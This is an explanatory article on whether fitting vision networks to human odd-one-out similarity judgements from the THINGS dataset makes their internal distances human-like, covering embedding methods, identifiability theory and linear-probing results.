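# Does training a vision network on human similarity judgements make its internal geometry human-like?

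## What odd-one-out choices say about distances

A vision network is a computer program, trained on many pictures, that turns an image into a long list of numbers and uses that list for a task such as naming the object in the picture. Researchers often compare the similarity judgements of networks and people to find out whether the networks sort the world as people do. In a common test, the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures, say a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picks the one least like the other two. For a network, researchers find the two pictures whose lists of numbers are closest together and count the third picture as the network's pick.

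Researchers can also train a network on the human picks, which raises its agreement with people. The effect on the distances inside the network is much less clear. The network's picks come from those distances, so millions of correct picks put millions of constraints on them. But each pick depends only on which of three pairs is closest, and a great many arrangements of points share the same closest pairs.

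Behavioural alignment is agreement between a model's choices and human choices. Representational alignment is similarity between the model's representational geometry (the distances between all pairs of items) and a human one. Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, point out that perfect behavioural alignment is necessary for perfect representational alignment if the readout (the rule that turns internal activity into a choice) stays fixed. They do not claim that it is sufficient, since systems with very different internal workings can produce identical outputs.

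### From a picture to a table of distances

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. The activities of the p units in one layer form a vector, which is a point in a space with p dimensions. Most studies of this kind use a layer near the end of the network, just before the numbers become scores for particular labels.

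There are several ways to measure how close two images' points are. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between them. The dot product, a measure of similarity, multiplies the two vectors unit by unit and adds up the results, so it grows in magnitude as the vectors get longer. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, leaving only the angle between the vectors. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used cosine similarity because it nearly always matched human choices at least as well as the dot product did. The three measures can rank pairs of images differently unless all the vectors have the same length.

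A dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between every pair of items. For 1,854 images it has 1,854 rows and 1,854 columns, but the two halves mirror each other, which leaves 1,717,731 distinct entries. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by making one such table for each, using the same images, and correlating the entries. *Representational geometry*, a 2013 review by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rogier Kievit, explains the advantage of comparing distances rather than activity. Comparing activity directly requires knowing which unit in the network corresponds to which patch of brain tissue, which is hard to find out and generally takes a separate dataset. RSA avoids this problem because the distance between two images, such as a dog and a hammer, can be compared across systems without matching their units.

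The correlation can be Pearson's, which uses the values themselves, or Spearman's, which uses only their rank order. Muttenthaler and colleagues report Spearman correlations, while the group that collected the main human dataset reports Pearson. The choice can determine whether a network's geometry is judged human-like.

### Four objects, four identical answers

Take four objects, a, b, c and d, and suppose that both the human similarities and the model's similarities are known exactly.

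| Pair | Human similarity | Model similarity | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| cd | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2 | 2 |
| ac | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 6 |
| bc | 0.25 | 0.20 | 4 | 5 |
| ad | 0.20 | 0.25 | 5 | 4 |
| bd | 0.10 | 0.30 | 6 | 3 |

Four objects make four triplets. In a-b-c and a-b-d, the closest pair is ab for both the human and the model, so both pick c as the odd one out in the first triplet and d in the second. In a-c-d and b-c-d, the closest pair is cd for both, so both pick a in the first and b in the second. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model picks the same item as the human, so here it is 100%.

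The model's geometry matches the human geometry less well. The squared rank differences add up to 20, so Spearman's formula gives a correlation of 1 − (6 × 20)/(6 × 35), or 0.43. The model ranks the four weak pairs in exactly the reverse of the human order. No triplet could have revealed this, because each pick shows only that one pair is more similar than the other two, not how those two compare with each other. Together, the four picks show that ab and cd each rank above all four weak pairs, which settles 8 of the 15 possible comparisons between pairs. They don't settle the order of ab and cd, because those two pairs never appear in the same triplet.

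Pearson's correlation for the same table is 0.93, mostly because of the large gap between the two strong pairs and the rest. The reversal at the bottom barely affects it. Someone who reported only that figure would conclude that the model's distances nearly matched human ones.

With 1,854 objects rather than four, pairs can also be compared indirectly. If ac beats ce in one triplet and ce beats bc in another, then ac must be more similar than bc, even though nobody compared the two directly. Adding objects therefore leaves less slack in the distances. The slack should shrink least for pairs that are far apart, because people seldom choose them as the most similar pair in a triplet.

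### Choices as probabilities

People also disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves, so the usual model of the task predicts probabilities. Write S for the similarity of a pair. The probability that c is the odd one out of a, b and c is

$$p(c) = \frac{\exp(S_{ab}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T)+\exp(S_{ac}/T)+\exp(S_{bc}/T)}$$

This is the softmax function applied to the three pair similarities. The temperature T sets how noisy the choices are. When T is near zero, the item outside the closest pair is almost always chosen as the odd one out, and when T is very high, each item has a one-third chance of being chosen.

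Under this rule, the choices are more informative than the toy case suggests. The logarithm of p(c)/p(b) is (S_ab − S_ac)/T. If people follow the rule and enough of them judged every triplet, the frequencies of their answers would therefore reveal all the similarities up to a common shift and a common scale. Accuracy discards much of this information about the geometry because it depends only on the most likely answer.

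The number of answers needed can be large, though. With T set to 1, the human similarities in the table give probabilities of 0.48 for c, 0.27 for b and 0.25 for a. Confirming at two standard errors that b's probability is higher than a's would take roughly 12,000 answers to that one triplet.

### The THINGS judgements

The largest collection of human odd-one-out judgements has only one answer for nearly every triplet. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4,699,160 judgements from 12,340 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They cover 1,854 photographs, each of a different nameable object. Participants saw three pictures side by side and clicked on the odd one. The researchers asked them to focus on the object and gave no hint about what should make something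 odd. A set of 20 trials paid ten cents, and the median answer took 2.8 seconds. The researchers collected 5.5 million answers and discarded about 15% of them, which came from people who clicked too fast, answered too repetitively or gave several different ages.

The missing instruction is deliberate, because the third object provides the context that determines which property matters. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a tomato, which goes with milk if the third picture is a table, because tomato and milk are both food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. Averaging a pair's similarity over many third objects is meant to approximate their similarity in general.

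How much of the space do 4.7 million judgements cover? The number of possible triplets is

$$\frac{1854 \times 1853 \times 1852}{6} \approx 1.06 \text{ billion}$$

so people have judged about 0.44% of them. Pairs fare better, because each triplet contains three. Leaving aside the judgements reserved for measuring noise, 4.57 million triplets contain 13.7 million pairs, and spread over 1.72 million distinct pairs that makes 7.99 appearances each. Dog and hammer, in other words, have met about eight third objects out of a possible 1,852. A raw tally of how often the two stayed together would move in steps of one eighth, which is far too coarse to rank the weak pairs. Any fine-grained human distance from this dataset has to borrow strength from other triplets.

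The data also include only one photograph per object, so they can be used to estimate the distance between a dog and a hammer, but not between two photographs of dogs.

### How well could any model do?

The odd one out is obvious in "cat, dog, candelabra", but people disagree about "knife, table, candelabra", so no model can predict everyone's answer. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given this disagreement. The most useful estimate for what follows is 67.8%, from Avitan and Golan (2025), *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They used 1,000 triplets, each answered by about 30 people. For each triplet, they held out each person's answer in turn, checked whether the majority vote of the others matched it, and calculated the percentage of matches. They then averaged these percentages over the triplets. If 18 of 30 people choose the table as the odd one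 out, the majority vote predicts 18 of the 30 held-out answers, and that triplet contributes 60%.

Hebart and colleagues had computed slightly different ceilings, 67.7% to 68.9% across three sets of triplets, by taking the share of the most popular answer. They note that this method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because random variation in a sample inflates the top answer's share. With chance at 33.3%, the usable range is about 34 points, so a gain of two or three points is roughly 6% to 9% of that range.

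The 68% ceiling applies to a model that gives the same answer for everybody. When the same person saw the same triplet twice within a session, the two answers agreed 86.3% of the time. That number is probably inflated, since only 16 to 20 trials separated the repeats and people may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the apparent noise comes from stable differences between individuals. A chef and an accountant, for example, may each have a consistent geometry of foods, and pooling their data would blur the two together. The existing data can't separate such individual geometries, because the average participant judged only about 380 triplets.

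### A human geometry inferred from choices

To get from sparse answers to a full table of human distances, researchers fit a human embedding: coordinates for each object, inferred from the choices alone. Zheng and colleagues introduced the first widely used method, SPoSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding). In the version that Hebart and colleagues ran on the full dataset, each object starts with 90 random numbers between zero and one. For each triplet the program computes the three dot products, turns them into probabilities with the softmax rule, and nudges the coordinates so that the human's actual choice becomes more likely. It minimises

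$$-\sum_{t}\log p(\text{choice}_t) + \lambda\sum_{i,f}|x_{if}|, \qquad x_{if}\ge 0$$

where x_if is the value of object i on dimension f. The second term charges a price for every non-zero value, so most values shrink towards zero and each object keeps only a few dimensions. The researchers then delete the dimensions on which no object reaches 0.1. They ran the procedure 72 times from different random starts and kept the most reproducible result, which had 66 dimensions. People can put names to many of these, such as "animal-related" or "colourful". The embedding predicts 64.1% of held-out choices, around nine tenths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

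*VICE* (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings; Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues, 2022) is a later method that replaces each coordinate with a bell curve, whose mean is the estimated value and whose spread is the uncertainty about it. Its prior assumption is that a value is either practically zero or drawn from a wide range. VICE keeps a dimension only if more than five objects have values on it that are reliably above zero, a rule that replaces SPoSE's hand-set cut-off. On 1.46 million judgements, the two methods were about equally accurate (63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE), but VICE needed 44 dimensions on average and SPoSE 52. With only 5% of the data, VICE still did much better than guessing, while SPoSE did barely better.

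So accuracy does not determine the embedding. Using a more recent method, *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reports 35 dimensions from the 4.7 million judgements, with an accuracy of 63.97%, compared with 66 dimensions and 64.12% for SPoSE. But the number of dimensions is a poor guide to the distances. Zheng and colleagues show that SPoSE can merge two nearly identical dimensions into one, their sum divided by √2, which leaves the similarities almost unchanged and lowers the penalty on those dimensions by about 30%. Two embeddings with very different dimensions can therefore have nearly the same geometry.

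A better check is to measure some human similarities densely and see whether the embedding predicts them. Zheng and colleagues did this with 48 objects from 48 different categories. They collected answers to all 17,296 possible triplets and refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two of the 48. The refitted embedding got only 59.2% of the choices right, since these triplets were hard: no two objects came from similar categories. Yet its predicted similarity matrix correlated at 0.899 with the human one. Each entry in that matrix averages over 46 third objects, and the averaging removes most of the noise that limits accuracy on single choices. This is the four-object example turned around, with mediocre accuracy and very good distances. (The correlation is Pearson's, so the weak pairs may be in worse order than 0.899 suggests.)

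Enlarging the dataset also improved SPoSE's distances without improving its accuracy, which was 64.6% with 1.46 million judgements and 64.1% with 4.7 million. Hebart and colleagues compared both embeddings with eight existing sets of similarity ratings within single categories, such as animals or vehicles. The embedding trained on the larger dataset predicted seven of the eight better, with a mean gain of 0.041 in correlation. Distances between objects in the same category had improved, but accuracy was measured on random triplets, which seldom include two such objects.

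These checks give good reason to treat the embeddings as summaries of human similarity, but they don't show that the embeddings measure anything inside a person's head. SPoSE assumes that similarity is a dot product. Zheng and colleagues also tried Euclidean distance and got similar, slightly worse predictions, so the choices only weakly favour the dot product. Both SPoSE and VICE assume that all participants share one set of coordinates. Hebart and colleagues correlate a 1,854-by-1,854 table of human similarities with brain recordings. Because people answered so few of the possible triplets, the table contains choice probabilities predicted by SPoSE, averaged for each pair over all 1,852 third objects.

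Later work sometimes overlooks this. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) calls the SPoSE embedding a "ground-truth human semantic space". Avitan and Golan are more careful and describe VICE as a surrogate for human representations. The difference matters most for a network that was itself trained on THINGS choices. If its distances move towards those of VICE, two models fitted to the same answers have become more alike, as one would expect whether or not either matches human distances. Independent evidence has to come from brain recordings or from human judgements in a different task, such as arranging pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together.

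## Why identical outputs leave the representation open

In the four-object example, the choices matched even though the distances differed, because each choice carries so little information. Richer outputs would not fully solve the problem, because even a network's exact numerical outputs for every possible input do not determine the distances in its hidden layers, the layers between the input and the output.

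Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the extent of this freedom in a network simple enough to analyse completely. Its first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ to give the hidden activity, h = W₁x. Its second layer multiplies h by another matrix, W₂, to give the output, W₂W₁x. A single layer with the weights W₂W₁ could compute the same output, so the hidden layer doesn't extend what the network can compute. But the hidden activity still has a geometry, so the network can be used to study how much of that geometry the task determines.

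### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

Let G be an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, G⁻¹, undoes its effect. Insert G after the first layer and G⁻¹ before the second:

$$(W_2G^{-1})(GW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

Every output stays the same, even for inputs that nobody has tried, but the hidden activity is now Gh instead of h. G preserves the distances between points if it only rotates or reflects them, but generally changes those distances if it stretches the points.

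Suppose three images have the hidden activities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 1), and the second layer passes both numbers on unchanged. If G multiplies the first number by 5 and the second by 0.2, the points move to (5, 0), (0, 0.2) and (3, 0.2).

| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1.41 | 5.00 |
| First and third | 1.08 | 2.01 |
| Second and third | 0.60 | 3.00 |

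Before the stretch, the second and third images are closest together, so the first is the odd one out. Afterwards, the first and third are closest, so the odd one out is the second. The same change occurs if similarity is measured by dot product or cosine. The new second layer divides the first number by 5 and multiplies the second by 5, so both networks give exactly the same output for every input. But a researcher who scored them by their hidden distances would get a different odd one out from each network for this triplet.

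Besides inserting G, the hidden layer can carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels it out. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with 16 items arranged in a hierarchy. For each item, the network has to output 31 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a pea is alive, a plant or a vegetable. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activities of the 16 items form the shape of an elephant. The similarities between the items then have plenty of structure, but it is unrelated to the hierarchy.

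### Which solutions fix the geometry

Braun and colleagues group the perfect solutions by what they minimise besides the error. The "size" of a matrix here is the sum of its squared entries.

| Solution | What it also minimises | Hidden similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Free |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Free |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
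| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

The three-point example shows why the minimum representation-norm solution rules out the stretch. Before the stretch, the squared hidden activities sum to 3.36 and the squared second-layer weights to 2, for a total of 5.36. The stretch raises the total to 59.12, because G enlarges one part of the hidden activity and G⁻¹ enlarges one of the second-layer weights. Only rotations and reflections leave the total unchanged, and they also preserve distances.

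The two fixed geometries also differ from each other. In the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm solution reproduces the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with the similarities of the raw inputs. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still correlate imperfectly under RSA, even when the data fully determine each network's geometry. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among the perfect solutions of a small task, any RSA correlation that involved a least-squares solution varied unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function.

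### Noise and generalisation

A linear network can generalise equally well with different internal geometries, because the error on new data depends only on the product W₂W₁, and G cancels out of that product. Input noise with variance σ² adds σ²/2 times the size of W₂W₁ to the expected error, so robustness to it favours least-squares solutions, but these can also have different internal geometries.

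Noise in the weights is different because it acts on each layer separately. The hidden activity multiplies random errors in W₂, and W₂ multiplies random errors in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is proportional to the size of the hidden activity plus the size of W₂, which is the quantity that the minimum representation-norm solution minimises. A network that has to tolerate faulty weights therefore can't make its hidden activity huge in one direction and tiny in another. Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for such robustness might explain why brains and artificial networks often develop similar geometries, but they present this as a possible bias of learning, not a general law.

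Real vision networks aren't linear, and nobody has fully described their solutions, so Braun and colleagues simulated a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Its 1,024 hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative. After ordinary training, they altered the weights until the hidden activities for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label of every training image stayed the same. In a stricter experiment they preserved the exact outputs, not just the labels, for example by adding hidden units that the second layer ignores, or by multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. These changes, too, could replace the similarities that training had produced with ones unrelated to the task. They didn't raise the error on test images, but they made the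 network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

The elephants had to be put into the geometry on purpose. Before that, the digit network's geometry grouped the digits sensibly, and the theory doesn't describe which solutions training tends to reach. The results therefore mean that good outputs alone are no evidence against a bizarre geometry, but they don't predict that ordinary networks have one.

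### The implication runs one way

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, without assuming linear networks. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the answer that the other lacks, and representationally similar if neither contains information about the input image that the other lacks. Two representations that match on the image must also match on every task whose answer depends only on the image, because such an answer is a simplification of the image. Matching on one task does not guarantee matching on the image, because two networks can keep the same task-relevant information and discard different details that the task doesn't require.

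"Usable" information is whatever a chosen family of predictors can extract, so whether two layers count as identical depends on the family. The stretched and unstretched layers in the three-point example count as identical if any linear map is allowed, since G is itself a linear map, but as different if only rotation and uniform scaling are allowed. RSA scores correlate closely with the rotation-and-scaling measure (R² = 0.91 in fully connected networks), so requiring similar distances is stricter than allowing any linear map.

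Almudévar and Ortega tested the one-way implication on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For each pair, they trained a small connecting map from one network's layer into the remaining layers of the other, in both directions, and checked whether the combined network kept at least 95% of its original accuracy. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the share of pairs that passed approached 100%. Many pairs with low similarity also passed. The sample included no transformers, the design behind many current vision models, and every comparison was between networks of the same broad type.

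They also found that layers matched better on 20 broad image categories than on the 100 narrower ones that make them up. A task with finer distinctions leaves less room for hidden differences, and odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects require very fine distinctions.

### What choices can fix

Odd-one-out training has another advantage over the two-layer network, which is that its readout usually has no weights of its own. In linear probing, researchers fit a linear map W on top of a frozen network's features X. Avitan and Golan compute the similarities as the dot products of the mapped features,

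$$S = (XW)(XW)^\top$$

and take the choice straight from S. There is no second layer in which G⁻¹ could hide. Inserting a stretch after W changes S and therefore the predicted choices. In the three-point example the pick would switch from the first image to the second, and human answers would count against one of the two versions.

Under the softmax rule, unlimited answers would determine the similarities up to a common scale, set by T, and a common added constant. The logarithm of p(c)/p(b) is (S_ab − S_ac)/T, because the two probabilities share a denominator. If 60% of people pick c, 30% pick b and 10% pick a, then S_ab exceeds S_ac by T times the logarithm of 2, or 0.69T, and S_ac exceeds S_bc by 1.10T. Pairs that never share a triplet can be compared through a third pair. The difference S_ab − S_cd, which the bare picks in the four-object example left open, is (S_ab − S_ac) + (S_ac −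 S_cd).

Neither gap matters much for RSA, since a common scale or constant doesn't affect Pearson or Spearman correlations. A subtler gap arises in converting dot products to Euclidean distances. The squared Euclidean distance between images a and b is S_aa + S_bb − 2S_ab, but triplets don't measure an image's similarity to itself (S_aa or S_bb). The conversion therefore needs an extra assumption, typically that the images occupy few dimensions.

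That assumption strongly constrains the representation. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, study a version of the task in which people say whether i is closer to j or to k, and the log odds of their answer equal a difference of squared distances. They prove that these differences determine all the squared distances up to one added constant, and that the constant is also determined if n points lie in d dimensions and n is greater than d + 2. This is because adding the same amount to every squared distance generally requires more dimensions. At the extreme, if all distances are equal, 1,854 points need 1,853 dimensions.

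*Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) shows that the ordering of distances alone, without choice rates, is also enough to recover the points, up to rotation, reflection, shift and scale, as the number of points grows. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) studies the same question for points on a sphere, the case that applies to cosine similarity.

According to Jain and colleagues, the number of answers required grows roughly as dn log n. For 1,854 objects (n) and the 66 dimensions of SPoSE (d), that is about 920,000, well below the 4.7 million THINGS judgements. This is encouraging but only a rough guide, because the formula omits a constant factor that could be large. The result also concerns the average error over all pairs, so individual pairs could still be badly wrong.

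All of this assumes that people follow the softmax rule with one shared set of similarities. Repeated answers to the same triplets could test that assumption. If it holds, the difference between the similarities ab and ac plus the difference between ac and ad must equal the difference between ab and ad, and each difference comes from a separate triplet. If the third object changes which properties people attend to, as with the tomato, the milk and the wine, the two sides should not match. The THINGS data can't test this, because the 1,000 triplets with about 30 answers each were drawn at random from a billion and almost never share objects in the way the test needs.

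### What stays free

With real data, distances between sparsely judged pairs are the least certain. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) notes that a small set of triplets is easy to satisfy but doesn't determine a unique arrangement. The average THINGS pair appears only about eight times, so its fitted distance depends heavily on the model's assumptions, such as a small number of dimensions or the features a network already has.

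Distances between new images depend on the features too. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, analyse nearly the same set-up as linear probing, with fixed features and a metric learned from triplets. They show that the metric, and therefore the distances between unseen items, can be recovered if the metric has few dimensions and the features of the judged items span the whole feature space. But 1,854 images cannot span a layer of 2,048 units, a common size. Human choices don't constrain the map in the directions that no judged image occupies. If a new image differs from the old ones in those directions, its distances come from the original network and the fitting penalty. And if people care about a property that the features don't encode linearly, more data on the old images won't make a linear map right about the new ones.

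The constraint does not apply to earlier layers. A linear map on a frozen network leaves them unchanged. Retraining the whole network changes them, but the choices depend on them only through the final layer, so later layers can compensate for a stretch in an earlier one, as W₂G⁻¹ does.

The full freedom of G returns when a model's answer passes through a further decoder, as when a multimodal language model looks at three pictures and says in words which is the odd one out. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that turn a hidden vector into answer probabilities by comparing it with one learned vector per answer. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the hidden space, their hidden vectors still match only up to an invertible linear map such as G. Nearly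 identical probabilities don't guarantee even a linear match. In one construction, the divergence between two models' probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of how well a linear map could match their hidden vectors never rose above 0.001, where 1 is a perfect match.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice. They trained an image classifier with a two-dimensional hidden space twice and got test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses.

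## Fitting a linear map on top of a frozen network

Linear probing is the least invasive way to train on odd-one-out choices, because it fits only a linear map and leaves the network unchanged. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) gave each network feature its own weight, which nearly doubled the variance explained in human similarity ratings. *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity* (Attarian, Roads and Mozer, 2020) used more general linear maps, which raised the accuracy of predicting people's choices between bird photographs from 67.8% to 90.3%. The current line of work starts with *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler and colleagues), which scored dozens of networks against the THINGS choices, first with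 the networks' own distances and then after fitting a linear map.

### How the networks' own distances score

In a zero-shot evaluation, researchers check how often the network's own distances match the human answer, without fitting anything. The scores ranged from 37.0% to 53.9%. Chance is 33.3%, and Muttenthaler and colleagues put the ceiling at 67.2%, so the best network got about three fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling.

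The table shows a few of the networks. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet accuracy is the share of its test images that a network labels correctly.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy, own distances | Odd-one-out accuracy, after linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
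| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | ImageNet images without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images paired with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About 3 billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy were barely correlated (0.099). AlexNet, an old and fairly weak classifier, scored 13 points higher than ViT-L/16 on the odd-one-out task. The triplet format doesn't explain the weak correlation, because the correlation rose to 0.70 on artificial triplets whose right answer came from category labels (two vehicles and a non-vehicle, for example).

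Size and architecture also matter little. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, which have different architectures but were trained in the same way, scored 50.4% and 51.7% on the odd-one-out task, although their ImageNet accuracies were 73.6% and 80.8%. Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relationship between a network's number of parameters and its odd-one-out accuracy.

The training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, makes much more difference. A ResNet-50 trained on slightly blurred labels (label smoothing) scored 45.8%, while one trained to match images to labels by angle alone scored 52.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies differ by about a quarter of a point. Training data also matter. A small vision transformer, ViT-B/32, improved from 37.5% to 44.7% when trained on the larger ImageNet-21K instead of the usual 1,000 categories.

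Newer studies also point to the objective. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared 45 models with people on visual grouping tasks. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the human observers, only four matched people's errors as well as people match one another's. Which kind of grouping was human-like depended on the training objective, not the class of model. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet into as few as eight broad classes. Distances in these networks correlated better with those in the 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding than did distances in any other network they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which learned from far more images.

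That result is striking, but the embedding used for comparison makes it easier to achieve. THINGS triplets contain random objects, so people mostly separate broad categories such as animals and tools, and an embedding fitted to their answers groups objects in the same way. A network that has learned eight broad classes should therefore match the embedding well, regardless of how it represents the difference between two kinds of bird.

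### Which concepts the networks miss

An average score of 50% could mean that a network is mediocre on every kind of triplet or that it fails on particular kinds. To find out which, Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then sorted these triplets by the VICE dimension that best explained why the two similar objects belong together.

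Networks matched human similarity judgements well for food and animals. They did badly on sports-related and royal objects, especially if they were trained on ImageNet. A crown and a throne don't look alike, so training a network only to tell categories apart does little to place them close together. CLIP-like networks did much better on both the sports and royal concepts, possibly because captions connect such objects. But on vehicles they were among the worst until the researchers fitted a linear map.

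Most ImageNet networks still erred 10% to 30% of the time on triplets where VICE predicts that nearly everyone gives the same answer, so human disagreement doesn't fully explain their errors. CLIP-like networks and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors on these triplets.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared the networks with one another. Pairs that made similar odd-one-out choices nearly always had similar geometries, as measured by linear CKA, which compares two whole tables of similarities. So for networks not fitted to odd-one-out choices, agreement on choices is a fair guide to agreement on distances. This may not hold after fitting, because a fitted map only has to get the choices right.

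### What the map learns

The linear map is a square matrix W with as many rows as the layer has features, and it moves each image's feature vector x to Wx. With dot products as similarities and the softmax rule for the choices, Muttenthaler and colleagues choose W to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\log p(\text{choice}_s)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad S_{ij}=(Wx_i)^\top(Wx_j)$$

The first term gets smaller as the human choices become more probable. The second is λ times the sum of the squared entries of W. Without this penalty, the map could easily overfit, because a layer with 768 features needs a matrix with 589,824 entries and the training set had only about 433,000 triplets.

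Any such matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretch or shrink along each axis, then another rotation. The last rotation doesn't affect dot products, so the probe learns which directions in the feature space to stretch and which to shrink. A direction can be any weighted mix of the original features. For example, if some mix of 200 features separates living from non-living things, the map can make it count ten times as much, and it can remove another mix that tracks the colour of the background.

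The linear map W can't add information that the features lack. If a network gives a violin and a cello the same features, every W maps them to the same point. W also can't extract information that the features encode non-linearly. Take four objects with the features (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose people find the first two alike and the last two alike. The first pair coincides only if W sends (1, 1) to zero, and the second pair only if W sends (1, −1) to zero. A matrix that does both sends everything to zero, so all four objects land on the same point. A non-linear map could separate the pairs. Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't try one, which they name as a limitation.

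Because of this restriction, if a linear map brings a network to 61%, most of what people use in this task was already in the features, though perhaps with the wrong weight. Avitan and Golan found that fitting the map makes the geometries of quite different networks more similar, so a good score is weaker evidence about which network is most human-like.

### Pictures the map has never met

To test the map on new images, Muttenthaler and colleagues split the objects, rather than the triplets, into two parts, with two thirds for training and the rest for testing. They kept a triplet only if all three of its objects were in the same part, which discarded two thirds of the data and left about 54,000 triplets for testing. The loss is justified because, if they had split the triplets at random, the same object could have appeared in both training and test triplets, and the map could have used what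 it learned about that object in training on the test.

On these new objects, CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 46.7% to 60.6%, which took it from about 40% to about 80% of the way between chance and the ceiling. The caption-trained networks and ViT-G/14 all reached between 60% and 61.5%, while most ImageNet networks reached 50% to 57%. Because the caption-trained networks scored so similarly despite training on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the remaining gap. VICE gets 64%, but its training data included every object it is tested on.

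Before the fit, caption-trained networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score worse on the odd-one-out task, but this pattern disappeared afterwards. CLIP RN50, the weaker classifier, initially scored 52.8% and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 46.7%, but with the map ViT-L/14 scored slightly higher. It encoded more about the properties people care about than its raw distances showed.

All these results are about choices. To test whether the network's distances had also become more human-like, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the map fitted to THINGS, without refitting, to two datasets from a different task. In this multi-arrangement task, people drag pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together, and the distances between the pictures give a full dissimilarity matrix. One dataset has 118 natural images and the other has 144, with 20 participants each. The map substantially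 improved the correlation between the network's distances and the human ones on both datasets.

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) fitted nearly the same map to all 4.7 million choices and reported exact figures. They also added a third dataset, from Peterson and colleagues, in which people rated the similarity of pairs of pictures from 0 to 10. The table gives Spearman correlations between the network's similarities and the human ones, before and after applying the map.

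| Network | Arrangement, 144 images | Arrangement, 118 images | Ratings of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | 0.386 → 0.650 | 0.557 → 0.721 | 0.364 → 0.701 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.355 → 0.638 | 0.363 → 0.732 | 0.260 → 0.688 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on 2 billion images | 0.292 → 0.620 | 0.395 → 0.735 | 0.314 → 0.689 |

This is the first real evidence that fitting choices can make distances more human-like. The images were new, the task was different, and Spearman's formula uses the order of all the pairs, including the weakly similar ones that odd-one-out answers constrain least. There would be no reason to expect gains this large from a map that had only learned to satisfy the triplets, as in the four-object example. The breadth of THINGS probably helps, because Peterson and colleagues had found that weights fitted to one kind of object, such as fruits, were of little use for another,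 such as animals, and the THINGS choices cover both and many other kinds.

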